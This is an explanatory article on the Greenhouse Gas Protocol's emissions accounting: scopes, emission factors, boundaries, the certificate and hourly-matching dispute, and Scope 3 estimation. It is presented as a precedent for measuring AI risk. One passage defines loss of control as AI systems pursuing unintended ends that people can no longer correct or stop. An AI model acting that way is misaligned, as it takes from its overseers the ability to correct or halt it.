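# The Greenhouse Gas Protocol as a precedent for standardized AI risk measurement

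## What the Greenhouse Gas Protocol is and why it is compared with AI risk reporting

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a set of accounting rules that companies use to calculate the greenhouse gas emissions they are responsible for. Two private organisations, an environmental research institute and a business association, published its main standard in 2001, and most large companies now follow it. Disclosure laws in the European Union and California have since drawn on it. The Protocol's history interests people who work on AI governance because companies that build powerful AI systems already publish a good deal about the dangers of those systems but have no agreed way to measure them. Whether AI risk could have a similar standard depends a lot on what kind of standard the Protocol is.

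### Counting, disclosing and reducing

Food energy figures can illustrate the difference between a measurement convention, a disclosure rule and a reduction target. A measurement convention is an agreed method for producing a figure, so that different organisations calculate the same thing in the same way. For example, manufacturers usually calculate the energy in a chocolate bar by multiplying the grams of fat, protein and carbohydrate by 9, 4 and 4 kilocalories per gram and adding the results. Any manufacturer using this method would get 190 kilocalories for a bar with 10 grams of fat, 5 of protein and 20 of carbohydrate. A disclosure rule is a law or stock exchange listing requirement about who must publish what, such as the food law that requires the manufacturer to print the energy figure on the wrapper. Someone who decides to cut their intake from 2,500 to 2,000 kilocalories a day has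 set a reduction target.

Any of these can exist without the others. People counted calories long before food wrappers listed them. A law could also require a calorie figure without specifying how to calculate it. Manufacturers could then all comply while using different methods, and a shopper comparing two bars would partly be comparing those methods.

The Protocol is a measurement convention. It doesn't require anyone to publish anything, and a company can follow it fully while its emissions rise. The World Resources Institute (WRI) is one of the two organisations behind the Protocol. In WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) on the governance of corporate standards, its president calls the standards' effect on actual emissions "the ultimate measure of success" and ranks this above the number of companies that use the standards.

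### Who runs the Protocol and who uses it

In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast episode *From Corporate Standard to Climate Policy*, Danny Cullenward, a member of the Protocol's Independent Standards Board, describes the Protocol as "a rule book for how companies can report their own greenhouse gas emissions". He adds that it is a joint project rather than a separate organisation. The two partners are WRI, an environmental think tank in Washington, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a business association in Geneva with more than 200 member companies. In his account, the pairing mattered because WBCSD gave the rules credibility with business, and WRI did the same with environmental groups and researchers.

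Cullenward also calls the Protocol "a permission structure". A company that follows it can point to a method that many others have already accepted, instead of having to defend one it invented, so publishing its emissions figures is less risky.

The GHG Protocol reports that 97% of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed to CDP in 2023 used the Protocol. CDP is a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies. The 97% figure is widely cited, and WRI gave it as the current figure in its 2026 statement. It covers only large American companies that had already chosen to disclose, so it measures how completely the Protocol has displaced rival methods. It doesn't measure what share of the world's companies count their emissions at all.

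### The three scopes

Counting a company's emissions requires deciding which emissions belong to it. A car maker burns gas in its paint shops. It also buys electricity from coal-fired power stations and steel from mills that burn coal, and it sells cars that burn petrol for years. Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard About*, argues that the high-stakes question beneath the jargon is who is responsible for each ton.

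The Protocol sorts emissions into three scopes, which GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* defines by who owns or controls the source. Scope 1 is emissions from the company's own sources. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions in its value chain, meaning its suppliers, customers and investments. A company's emissions inventory is its account of these emissions for one year. Companies measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), converting methane and the other gases according to how strongly each one warms the planet.

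Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025* gives a sense of the proportions.

| Scope | What it covers at Volkswagen | 2025, million tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Fuel burned at its own sites and other direct sources | 2.7 |
| Scope 2 | Generation of the electricity and heat it buys | 4.0 or 0.9, depending on the method |
| Scope 3 | Suppliers, transport, use of the vehicles and engines it sells, and the rest of the value chain | 883.7 |

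The Protocol requires both Scope 2 figures, which describe the same purchases. The higher one uses average emission values for each country's electricity, and the lower one uses values for the suppliers and contracts Volkswagen chose.

Scope 3 dwarfs the rest. Within it, the use of sold products accounts for 85.2% and purchased goods and services for another 11.8%. Most of these emissions leave exhaust pipes and chimneys that belong to somebody else, and the same tonne can turn up as Scope 3 for Volkswagen and Scope 1 for a steel mill. The scheme allows for that overlap, because its purpose is to show each company everything it has some influence over. It is also lenient about it. The Corporate Standard, the Protocol's core document, requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 but, as the GHG Protocol itself explains, leaves them free to decide whether and how to account for Scope 3. At Volkswagen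 the optional part is more than 99% of the total. (Volkswagen does report it, under a separate Protocol standard for Scope 3.)

In the same annual report, Volkswagen calculates its emissions by the Protocol's conventions, publishes them under the rules of the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, the EU's detailed disclosure requirements, and compares them with a target it set itself. The target, which a separate body, the Science Based Targets initiative, validated, is to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions from production by 50.4% between 2018 and 2030. By the end of 2025 the cut had reached 60%. Volkswagen tracks this target with the supplier-specific method, which gives the lower Scope 2 figure, so the 60% depends partly on the choice of method.

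### The carbon footprint of AI is a separate subject

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol also covers emissions from the use of AI. When a company pays for a chatbot, generating the answers uses electricity, and the resulting emissions mostly belong in the company's Scope 3 as a purchased service. How to count them is still unsettled, though standards exist, including ISO/IEC 21031:2024, an international specification for the carbon intensity of software. The white paper *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) finds that no method has yet won wide acceptance. In its example, a hypothetical company spends $100,000 a year on an advanced model. An estimate based on spending alone gives 13.4 tonnes of CO2e, while one based on the AI provider's own energy data gives between 3.2 and 4.5 tonnes.

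All of that concerns emissions caused by AI. A Greenhouse Gas Protocol for AI risk would have to measure risks such as how likely a model is to help somebody carry out a serious cyberattack. A small, efficient model with a negligible carbon footprint could still pose that risk.

### What AI developers publish, and about which risks

Discussion of AI risk reporting centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish two kinds of document about risk. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. For example, it might commit the developer to tighter security or a delayed release if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A model report, often called a system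 card, is a document that a developer publishes or files with a particular model, describing its tests and safeguards. It is the nearest thing AI has to an emissions inventory, but its results can't be added up in a common unit, as emissions can in tonnes.

"AI risk" here covers misuse, malfunction and loss of control. Misuse is when people use an AI system to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development. Malfunction is when a system fails at something people rely on it for. For instance, a hospital's diagnostic model might miss skin cancers more often in patients with darker skin. Loss of control is when AI systems pursue ends their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Some of these harms are frequent and modest. Frontier developers' safety frameworks mostly address harms that could be enormous but may be very rare or may never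 have happened.

### The comparison with climate reporting

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), a study of what 200 of the world's largest companies disclose about AI risk, sets out the comparison in full. By its account, companies first reported on climate in inconsistent formats and language. Researchers and intermediary organisations then collected these reports systematically and showed where information was lacking. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a group convened by international financial regulators, published a common framework. This gave regulators something to standardise, and the framework became part of international reporting standards that some countries make mandatory.

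Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues, which found that listed companies in the United Kingdom cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the country began requiring them to publish their emissions in annual reports. This result makes the precedent appealing because, if it carries over to AI, a disclosure rule can change what companies do even when it sets no limit on them. Saeri and colleagues argue that corporate reporting on AI risk, which is voluntary, scattered and lacks a common vocabulary, "sits at the start of this trajectory."

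The Task Force's common framework was mainly a list of topics for companies to cover, such as who on the board oversees climate risk. For emissions figures, the Task Force could refer companies to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which had already existed for sixteen years. Climate reporting therefore had a measurement convention well before it had a common disclosure framework. AI risk reporting could get an agreed list of topics fairly soon and still lack a comparable measurement convention.

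Some people think a new framework is unnecessary. Partnership on AI's *Investors need better information about how companies are using AI* argues for better guidance on applying the reporting standards that companies already use. Such guidance would probably improve what companies write about AI, but it would not settle how to measure AI risk.

### Whether risk can be counted at all

ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* recommends drawing lessons from climate investing, but concedes that AI has "no equivalent of greenhouse gas emissions" to organise the effort around. This is the main doubt about the comparison, and even people who like the comparison raise it.

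Emissions are a physical quantity. A litre of diesel gives off roughly 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide whether it burns in a lorry or a generator, so the amounts from both can be added together. For most of Scopes 1 and 2, the fuel has also already been burned by the time anyone writes the report, so an auditor can check what happened. A risk, by contrast, is a judgement about what might happen. If a catastrophe has a one in a hundred chance of occurring each year, there is about a nine in ten chance that a decade will pass without one, and a company could report no catastrophes for those ten years even though the risk never fell.

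Saeri and colleagues face this difficulty too. They write that many AI risks have not yet materialised, so there are no base rates (past frequencies from which to project), and that where incidents do occur, the systems change too quickly for old incidents to be a good guide. They rely instead on a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, such as more than a million deaths, between 2025 and 2030 if business went on as usual. These estimates summarise the experts' opinions, and nobody could audit them the way an accountant audits fuel bills.

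However, the Protocol also accommodates forecasts, and a forecast can be by far the largest entry in an ordinary emissions inventory. Of Volkswagen's 883.7 million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions for 2025, 752.6 million come from the use of products it sold, and most of these have not yet been emitted. Volkswagen assumes that each car and light commercial vehicle it produced in 2025 will be driven 200,000 kilometres over its life, and it counts all of those lifetime emissions in 2025. For trucks and buses, the assumed distance ranges from 240,000 to 1,600,000 kilometres, depending on brand and model.

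A forecast of a car's lifetime emissions is tolerable because people can check its parts. Odometers on scrapped cars show how far they were driven, and laboratories can measure how much fuel an engine burns per kilometre. A forecast of harm from an AI model would need a similar link between something measurable now, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill, and later damage, but there is no collection of past cases from which to work out that link.

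## How a company calculates its own emissions and those of its electricity

Companies usually calculate their greenhouse gas emissions by multiplying something easy to count, such as the litres of diesel they bought, by an emission factor, the amount of gas assumed to come from each unit. They rarely measure the gases directly. GHG Protocol's *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard*, whose current edition dates from 2004, describes using emission factors as the most common approach. Forecasts of harm from AI have no equivalent of an emission factor.

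### The steps of the calculation

A company first sets its organisational boundary by deciding which plants, offices and subsidiaries count as its own. It then lists the sources of emissions within that boundary, which are mostly fuel burned in fixed equipment such as boilers, fuel burned in vehicles, chemical processes such as cement making, leaks, and the electricity the company buys. Companies can easily miss a source. When United Technologies, an aerospace manufacturer, set up its energy reporting in 1996, its staff thought the amount of jet fuel burned in engine tests might be small enough to leave out, but it made up 9 to 13% of the corporation's yearly energy use.

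Next the company collects activity data, the measured quantity of each activity. For fuel these usually come from purchase records, and for electricity from meters. It multiplies each quantity by an emission factor, converts the different gases into CO2e, and adds up the results:

**emissions = sum of (activity data × emission factor × global warming potential)**

The sum covers every gas from every source. Global warming potential converts an amount of a gas into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, so its value for carbon dioxide is 1. Many published emission factors, including most of those for electricity, are already in CO2e, so a company using them can skip the conversion.

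The formula leaves a company some freedom. The GHG Protocol prefers factors specific to a facility over generic ones, and it lets companies replace its own calculation tools with other methods that are more accurate or at least consistent with its approach. Five principles govern these choices:

- **Relevance:** the inventory reflects the company's emissions and serves the people who make decisions with it.
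- **Completeness:** it covers every source within the chosen boundary, and the company discloses and justifies anything it leaves out.
- **Consistency:** the company uses the same methods from year to year, so that its emissions can be compared over time.
- **Transparency:** the company discloses its assumptions and keeps an audit trail, so that an outsider with the same source data would get the same results.
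- **Accuracy:** the estimates are neither systematically too high nor too low, as far as anyone can judge, and the company reduces uncertainty as far as practicable.

The consistency principle concerns one company's figures over time, and the list includes no principle of comparability across companies. For example, when the Spanish power company Endesa sold six power plants in 2002, it also removed their emissions from the figures for its base year, the earlier year against which it measures progress. Otherwise the sale would have looked like a cut in emissions.

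GHG Protocol is revising its Corporate Standard and may change how the standard treats comparability. According to its *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), the working group considered making comparability a separate principle, but provisionally chose the milder option of extending the consistency principle to methods used "across multiple companies where relevant".

### Adding different gases together

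The conversion to CO2e has to account for how long each gas stays in the air. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it is there, but most of it breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Climate scientists compare gases by their global warming potential, which is the total heating effect of one kilogram of a gas over a fixed period, divided by that of one kilogram of carbon dioxide over the same period.

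The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that a tonne of methane causes about 28 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and a little over 80 times as much over 20. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether one is more worried about warming in the 2040s or over the next century. Corporate accounting uses 100 years by convention. The common unit used to add up emissions of different gases therefore includes a judgement about whose warming matters, and companies can share it because they all accept that judgement. Any common unit for AI risks would require agreement on judgements at least as contentious.

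### A worked example

A hypothetical small manufacturer runs some lorries, has a leaking gas pipe and buys electricity. Its diesel emits 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, which matches the US Environmental Protection Agency's published factor. In this example, the local grid emits an average of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh), about the same rate as a typical gas-fired power station.

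| Source | Activity data | Conversion | Result, tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel burned in its lorries (Scope 1) | 10,000 litres | 2.7 kg per litre | 27 |
| Methane leaked from its pipe (Scope 1) | 1 tonne | Global warming potential of 28 | 28 |
| Electricity it buys (Scope 2) | 2,000 MWh | 0.4 tonnes per MWh | 800 |
| Total | | | 855 |

With a 20-year horizon, the methane would count for about 81 tonnes instead of 28. Scope 1 would rise from 55 tonnes to 108, but the total would rise by only 6% because most of it comes from electricity. For an oil and gas company with leaky wells, the choice of horizon could change the total substantially.

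### Whose plant is it?

The manufacturer in the example owns everything outright, but large companies often share plants with partners. The Corporate Standard offers three ways to decide how much of a shared plant's emissions a company should count.

Under the equity share approach, a company counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest, so it counts 30% of the emissions from an operation in which it has a 30% stake. Under operational control, it counts all emissions from operations where it has full authority to introduce and implement operating policies, and none from the rest. Financial control follows the same all-or-nothing rule, but applies it to operations whose financial and operating policies the company can direct in order to profit from them. The exception is that partners with joint financial control each count their share.

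Suppose the manufacturer's site, with its 855 tonnes, is a joint venture. The manufacturer and a partner each own half and have joint financial control. The manufacturer's Scope 1 and 2 total then depends on the approach it picks and on who operates the site.

| Approach | Manufacturer runs the plant | Partner runs the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 427.5 tonnes | 427.5 tonnes |
| Financial control (joint) | 427.5 tonnes | 427.5 tonnes |
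| Operational control | 855 tonnes | 0 tonnes |

The partner may choose a different approach. If the manufacturer runs the plant and uses operational control while the partner uses equity share, the two companies together report 1,282.5 tonnes from a plant that emitted 855. If they swap approaches, they together report 427.5 tonnes, and half the plant's emissions appear in neither company's Scope 1 or 2. The GHG Protocol accepts double counting in voluntary reports as long as each company discloses its approach, but not in emissions trading, where a tonne has a price.

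A company can control a business without owning most of it, or own most of a business without controlling it. The Corporate Standard gives the example of a fictional chemicals group that owns 43% of one company and 56% of another but controls only the first. Under either control approach, the group counts all of the first company's emissions and none of the second's. Arrangements like this are common in the oil industry. In the standard's case studies, BP reports by equity share and Royal Dutch/Shell by operational control, so differences between their totals would partly reflect the different boundaries they use.

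The GHG Protocol working group's draft revision would narrow the choice by removing equity share, which only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions to CDP in 2023 used. The draft recommends financial control, which would bring emissions accounts closer to companies' financial accounts, but keeps operational control as an alternative. The group wanted more comparable figures, but also wanted the standard to remain compatible with disclosure rules that differ on which approach to use.

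### Two figures for the same electricity

Electricity emissions are harder to calculate than diesel emissions because every generator on a grid feeds the same wires, so a company can't tell which power station supplied it. This is why Volkswagen reports two Scope 2 figures. Since 2015, the Protocol has required companies to report one figure using a location-based method and, wherever contractual information exists, another using a market-based method.

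The manufacturer's 800 tonnes is a location-based figure because it uses the grid average. A market-based figure would depend on what the manufacturer chose to buy. It might have a power purchase agreement (a long-term contract for the output of, say, a particular wind farm), or it might buy renewable energy certificates. A generator typically receives one certificate for each MWh of renewable electricity it produces and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. For each certificate it buys, a company may count one MWh of its consumption as renewable.

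If the manufacturer buys 2,000 wind certificates, its market-based Scope 2 figure falls to zero and its total falls from 855 tonnes to 55, even though it still burns as much diesel, leaks as much methane and draws as much electricity from the same grid.

Real gaps between a company's reported emissions and those from its actual power use can be far larger. *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech’s bid to rewrite the rules on net zero* (2024), a Financial Times analysis published in The Irish Times, compared one technology giant's sustainability report with its actual power use. That power use caused 3.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in a year, while the report gave a net figure of 273 tonnes.

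The market-based method has to prevent two companies from claiming the same wind power. Suppose half of a grid's electricity comes from wind and half from fossil plants that emit 0.8 tonnes per MWh, so the average is 0.4. If some companies buy certificates for all the wind power, only fossil power remains, and everyone else should use 0.8. This rate for the unclaimed electricity is called the residual mix. Many places don't publish one, and the current rules then let companies use the grid average, which counts the wind power a second time.

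There is a reasonable case for the market-based figure. A factory has little control over the national grid, but it can choose which electricity to buy, and a purely location-based account would give it no credit for buying low-emission electricity. How much credit it deserves depends on whether the purchase reduced emissions.

### Whether certificates reduce emissions

*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn et al., 2022) concludes that companies' use of certificates is unlikely to lead to actual emission reductions. The likely reason is that buying a certificate often transfers a claim from one company to another without changing how electricity is generated. For example, a dam that has been running for forty years will keep running whether or not anyone buys its certificates.

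The researchers examined 115 companies whose climate targets the Science Based Targets initiative had approved. Certificates accounted for most of the Scope 2 reductions these companies reported between 2015 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops* puts the real reduction without them closer to 10%. Certificates let some firms announce cuts three times as large as they otherwise could, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Firms inflate green energy claims, study finds*. Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports that, if nothing changed, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts the companies had promised would not reflect any fall in pollution.

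These estimates treat certificates as having no effect, which may be too harsh on some of them. For example, a new solar farm may have needed the income from certificates to get built, unlike an old dam. Later work tries to separate good certificates from bad ones. *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025) also finds that a small group of companies would look better under stricter accounting, because they had replaced doubtful certificates with valid ones over time. Excluding the doubtful ones would raise these companies' reported emissions in the early years and make their later cuts look bigger.

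In a statement quoted by Bloomberg, the Science Based Targets initiative acknowledged growing concern about companies using "low-impact instruments" and said the best remedy was to revise the accounting rules for everyone. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol sets those rules and began revising its Scope 2 guidance in 2022.

### The dispute over hourly matching

At present a company can usually match certificates to its electricity use over a whole year. Solar certificates from July can cover electricity used on a December night, and certificates from a wind farm can cover a factory in another region that the wind farm could not supply.

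Supporters of hourly matching want to close both gaps by requiring clean electricity to be generated in the same hour the company uses it, by a source that could plausibly deliver to it. Suppose the manufacturer covers its 2,000 MWh with solar certificates alone and uses half of that electricity after dark. Under annual matching, its market-based Scope 2 figure is zero. Hourly matching would leave 1,000 MWh uncovered, adding 400 tonnes at the grid-average rate and raising the manufacturer's total from 55 tonnes to 455.

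The argument for hourly matching is partly about accuracy and partly about investment. If companies could no longer use cheap midday solar power to offset the electricity they use at night, they would have a reason to pay for batteries, transmission lines and sources that run around the clock. Kitco (2026) reports that ShareAction, a responsible-investment campaign group, gathered 14 investors with more than $1.2 trillion under management in support of hourly matching, although they wanted it phased in. ShareAction also argues that the current rules hide how exposed companies are to fossil fuels. Google, the best-known supporter among large companies, helped launch a marketplace for hourly certificates with Microsoft and the trading platform LevelTen Energy, according to the magazine Worth. But *Big Tech may fall short of green energy targets* reports that only a handful of companies back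 the proposal itself, including Google and the drug maker AstraZeneca.

Amazon and Meta are on the other side, as McDonnell (2025) describes in *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint*. In late 2022 they and several other companies founded the Emissions First Partnership. According to Certrec's *Are Renewable Energy Credits Enough?*, the partnership reasons that greenhouse gases have the same effect wherever they are emitted, so companies should buy clean power where it prevents the most emissions, even if that is on another grid.

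An ordinary inventory is attributional, meaning it divides actual emissions among companies. The Emissions First approach instead uses consequential accounting, which estimates how much an action changed total emissions compared with what they would have been without it. For electricity, this estimate uses the marginal emission rate, which is the emission rate of the power stations whose output changes because of the action.

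Suppose the manufacturer pays for a solar farm on a distant, coal-heavy grid. The farm produces 2,000 MWh a year and displaces coal power that would have emitted 0.9 tonnes per MWh, so it prevents 1,800 tonnes of emissions. If the manufacturer's own consumption causes 800 tonnes, the result under the marginal method is a net reduction of 1,000 tonnes. The same farm would earn no credit under hourly matching with a delivery requirement. A solar farm on a grid already full of solar power might prevent almost no emissions at noon, so it would earn almost no credit under the marginal method, even if it earned full credit under annual matching.

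Marginal accounting estimates what difference the company made, which is probably what most people care about. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the solar farm. An analyst has to estimate which existing power stations cut their output (the operating margin) and which future ones developers decided not to build (the build margin), and then decide how much weight to give each. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) includes a section of feedback on that weighting alone. The NewClimate Institute, a climate policy research group, objects that key parts of the Emissions First proposal repackage carbon offsetting, which would let big companies avoid dealing with their own difficult emissions.

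Critics of hourly matching also object to its cost. An analyst at the energy data company Veyt, quoted in *Big Tech may fall short of green energy targets*, expects certificates to become more expensive for hours and seasons with little renewable output. Companies facing higher prices might buy less clean power. The same article reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce have been among the Protocol's disclosed financial backers. Companies on both sides of the argument have therefore helped fund the body that has to settle it, and The Irish Times reports that they also funded research supporting their positions.

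### The consultation and its results

From 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026, the Protocol consulted the public on a proposal that would keep both Scope 2 figures. For the market-based figure, large organisations would have to match their contracts to their consumption hour by hour, and the electricity would have to be deliverable. Most organisations would be exempt from hourly matching, quite possibly including the small manufacturer in the example. Companies without hourly meter data could use standard consumption profiles, and a legacy clause would protect existing contracts. Where no residual mix existed, companies would have to use a fossil-fuel factor instead of the grid average. For the location-based figure, they would have to use the most precise emission factor that was free, public and credible.

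GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports 1,072 responses, of which companies submitted 43.5% and academic or research bodies 4.1%. About 70% of the responses came from Europe and Northern America, and seven came from sub-Saharan Africa. The survey had more than 180 numbered questions, which must have favoured organisations that could spare staff to answer them.

Of the 909 respondents who rated hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support, and only 12% of companies were in favour, according to OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026). The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) adds that NGOs and academics were split, while reporting programmes and data providers were more favourable. The delivery requirement also had low support overall, but among NGOs, academics, government institutions and consultants, more respondents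 favoured it than opposed it or stayed neutral. *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026) reports near-universal support for the legacy clause.

The result is good evidence that companies don't want hourly matching, but much weaker evidence about whether it would give a better figure, because the respondents were self-selected and many would have to pay for the change. The FRC, which regulates accounting and audit in the UK, found that the organisations it spoke to generally supported the aims of the proposals but worried about data, cost and administration. Tim Mohin, who became the Protocol's first chief executive in June 2026, says in Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard", but concedes that they differ a lot on what it should be.

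The argument about hours stems from a disagreement about what the market-based figure is for. Many respondents told the GHG Protocol that the figure already does its job, because it describes the electricity a company bought, which needs no physical connection to the electricity the company used. Others wanted the figure to steer money into new clean power, and some of them would accept certificates only from newer projects. Better data can't settle this, since the two groups could agree on the data for every megawatt-hour and still want companies to report different numbers.

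In July 2026 the Protocol's Independent Standards Board asked the working group to develop several market-based approaches, based on different theories of how reporting leads to change, instead of choosing one. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) sets out a related proposal for separate statements covering the physical inventory, contracts and certificates, and the estimated impact of a company's actions. A possible fourth statement would hold indicators not measured in CO2e, such as money contributed to climate projects.

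The manufacturer might then publish 855 tonnes, 55 tonnes and a claim to have prevented 1,800 tonnes elsewhere, each under its own heading. The white paper leaves open whether the new statements would be required. A full draft, to be written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, is due for public comment in the second quarter of 2027. Trellis reports that the finished standard should take effect in 2028.

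## How value-chain emissions are estimated

A company has to estimate its Scope 3 emissions because other companies and households hold most of the records needed to calculate them. Two accepted methods can give very different figures for the same purchase. This estimation problem is probably the part of the Protocol most similar to measuring AI risk.

### The 15 categories

GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* lists 15 categories of Scope 3 emissions. Eight are upstream, meaning they come from things the company buys, and seven are downstream, from things it sells, leases out or invests in.

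| Direction | Group | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Goods, equipment and energy | Purchased goods and services (1), capital goods such as machinery (2), fuel and energy activities outside Scopes 1 and 2, such as mining the coal for a power station (3) |
| Upstream | Transport and waste | Upstream transportation and distribution (4), waste from operations (5) |
| Upstream | Staff travel and rented assets | Business travel (6), employee commuting (7), upstream leased assets (8) |
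| Downstream | Products after sale | Downstream transportation and distribution (9), processing (10), use (11), end-of-life treatment (12) |
| Downstream | Assets and businesses that others run | Downstream leased assets (13), franchises (14), investments (15) |

Whether emissions count as upstream or downstream depends on who pays. If a furniture maker pays a haulier to take its tables to a shop, the lorry's emissions are upstream for the maker, even though the tables have already left the factory. If the shop pays, they are downstream.

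Each category also has a minimum boundary, which separates the emissions a company should count from those it may add. For example, a company that makes washing machines has to count the electricity the machines will use, but a company that makes laundry soap can leave out the electricity that heats the water, because the soap uses energy only indirectly.

### Why several companies count the same tonne

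The categories are designed not to overlap within one company's inventory, but the same tonne can appear in several companies' inventories, as with Volkswagen and a steel mill. Suppose a power station emits a tonne of carbon dioxide while supplying an office's refrigerators. That tonne is Scope 1 for the power company, Scope 2 for the office, and Scope 3 for both the company that made the refrigerators and the shop that sold them. Adding up the four inventories would give four tonnes. GHG Protocol therefore warns against adding Scope 3 figures across companies to find a region's total emissions.

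The Protocol accepts the overlap because each company can help prevent the tonne in a different way. The manufacturer can design a more efficient refrigerator, the shop can stock better models, and the office can use less electricity. If only one company counted the tonne, the others' inventories would omit emissions they could help prevent.

An AI developer and a hospital that uses its model could likewise both report the risk of the same misdiagnosis. That would be useful to each of them, as long as nobody added the two reported risks together.

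### Four estimates for one purchase of steel

GHG Protocol's *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2013) gives four methods for estimating emissions from purchased goods, which differ in how much data they use from the supplier. Suppose the small manufacturer from the earlier examples buys 1,000 tonnes of steel for $1 million. The emission factors below are invented for illustration.

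| Method | Data the manufacturer needs | Calculation | Result, tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-specific | Tonnes bought, and the steel mill's own emission factor for this product | 1,000 t × 0.5 | 500 |
| Hybrid | The mill's Scope 1 and 2 emissions for the order, and industry averages for everything further upstream | 300 + (1,000 t × 0.4) | 700 |
| Average-data | Tonnes bought, and an industry-average factor per tonne | 1,000 t × 1.9 | 1,900 |
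| Spend-based | Dollars spent, and an industry-average factor per dollar | $1 million × 1 kg per dollar | 1,000 |

In this example the mill melts scrap in an electric furnace, which emits far less than making steel from iron ore. The industry average mostly reflects steel made from ore, so the average-data method gives nearly four times the mill's own figure. The spend-based result happens to be closer because of the price and factor chosen here.

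The supplier-specific method uses a cradle-to-gate factor, which covers all emissions from extracting the raw materials until the product leaves the supplier's factory. Of the four methods, only this one fully reflects what this mill does. However, the GHG Protocol warns that more specific data isn't always more accurate. A supplier may keep poor records, or may know only its total emissions and have to divide them among its products (allocation).

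Allocating a supplier's emissions by its total revenue can give badly wrong results. For example, a supplier might have $100 million in revenue, half from steel and half from repairing machinery, and emit 60,000 tonnes, nearly all from steel. Allocating by total revenue would assign a $1 million steel order 1% of the emissions, or 600 tonnes. Allocating by steel revenue alone would assign it 2%, or 1,200 tonnes.

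The hybrid method needs less data from the supplier, which only has to know about its own operations. The manufacturer fills in the rest with averages, so the estimate misses anything unusual about the mill's own suppliers. In the example, the actual upstream emissions are 200 tonnes, but the average gives 400. The manufacturer also needs an average factor that it can split into stages. Otherwise it would count the mill's own emissions twice, once from the mill's data and once in the average.

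With the average-data method, the manufacturer looks up an emission factor in a database and multiplies it by the tonnes of steel in its purchase records. It needs no data from the mill, but the factor may be out of date, or describe another country or another way of making steel.

The spend-based method needs only the company's accounts. Its emission factors usually come from environmentally extended input-output models, which divide a country's emissions among industries by following the money that flows between them. In one GHG Protocol example, such a model might estimate that paper mills and their supply chains emit 1,520 tonnes of CO2e per $1 million of the mills' revenue. The method's great advantage is that the model covers the whole economy, so a company can estimate emissions for everything it buys. But the method assigns the same 1,520 tonnes to $1 million of expensive art paper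 and $1 million of cheap copier paper, although the copier paper order contains much more paper.

Companies mostly rely on the less specific methods. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3, Discussion Paper A.1* describes a survey of 230 organisations by the Science Based Targets initiative, in which only 6% used supplier-specific emission factors. Most of the organisations had set a climate target or promised to, so their data was probably better than usual. The paper also describes a 2022 study, commissioned by WRI, of a sample of companies' public reports to CDP. The study found that 82% of the Scope 3 data was secondary, meaning it did not come from the company's own value chain, and that fewer than half of the inventories had been verified at all.

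Even the supplier-specific factors in the survey, which are at the top of the hierarchy, typically combined measurements of the supplier's own operations with estimates for everything further up the supply chain.

### When prices change or a supplier cuts its emissions

A spend-based estimate changes with prices. If steel becomes 20% more expensive and the manufacturer buys the same 1,000 tonnes, its estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200 tonnes of CO2e, although nothing physical has changed. GHG Protocol tells companies to correct for inflation between the year of the emission factor and the year of the purchase. A general inflation index wouldn't correct for a rise in the price of steel alone, or for a discount that one buyer negotiated.

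Now suppose the mill switches to cleaner electricity, cuts its emissions to 0.2 tonnes per tonne of steel and charges 10% more. The supplier-specific figure falls from 500 to 200 tonnes. The average-data figure stays at 1,900, because one mill hardly affects an industry average. The spend-based figure rises from 1,000 to 1,100, so the manufacturer reports higher emissions even though the steel it buys is cleaner.

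Spend-based methods give companies a poor incentive. In the survey described by GHG Protocol, 57% of respondents said that a company using such a method can lower its estimated emissions only by reducing its procurement budget. Spending less may sometimes reduce actual emissions, but a company can also lower its estimate by switching to the cheapest supplier, which may well have the highest emissions.

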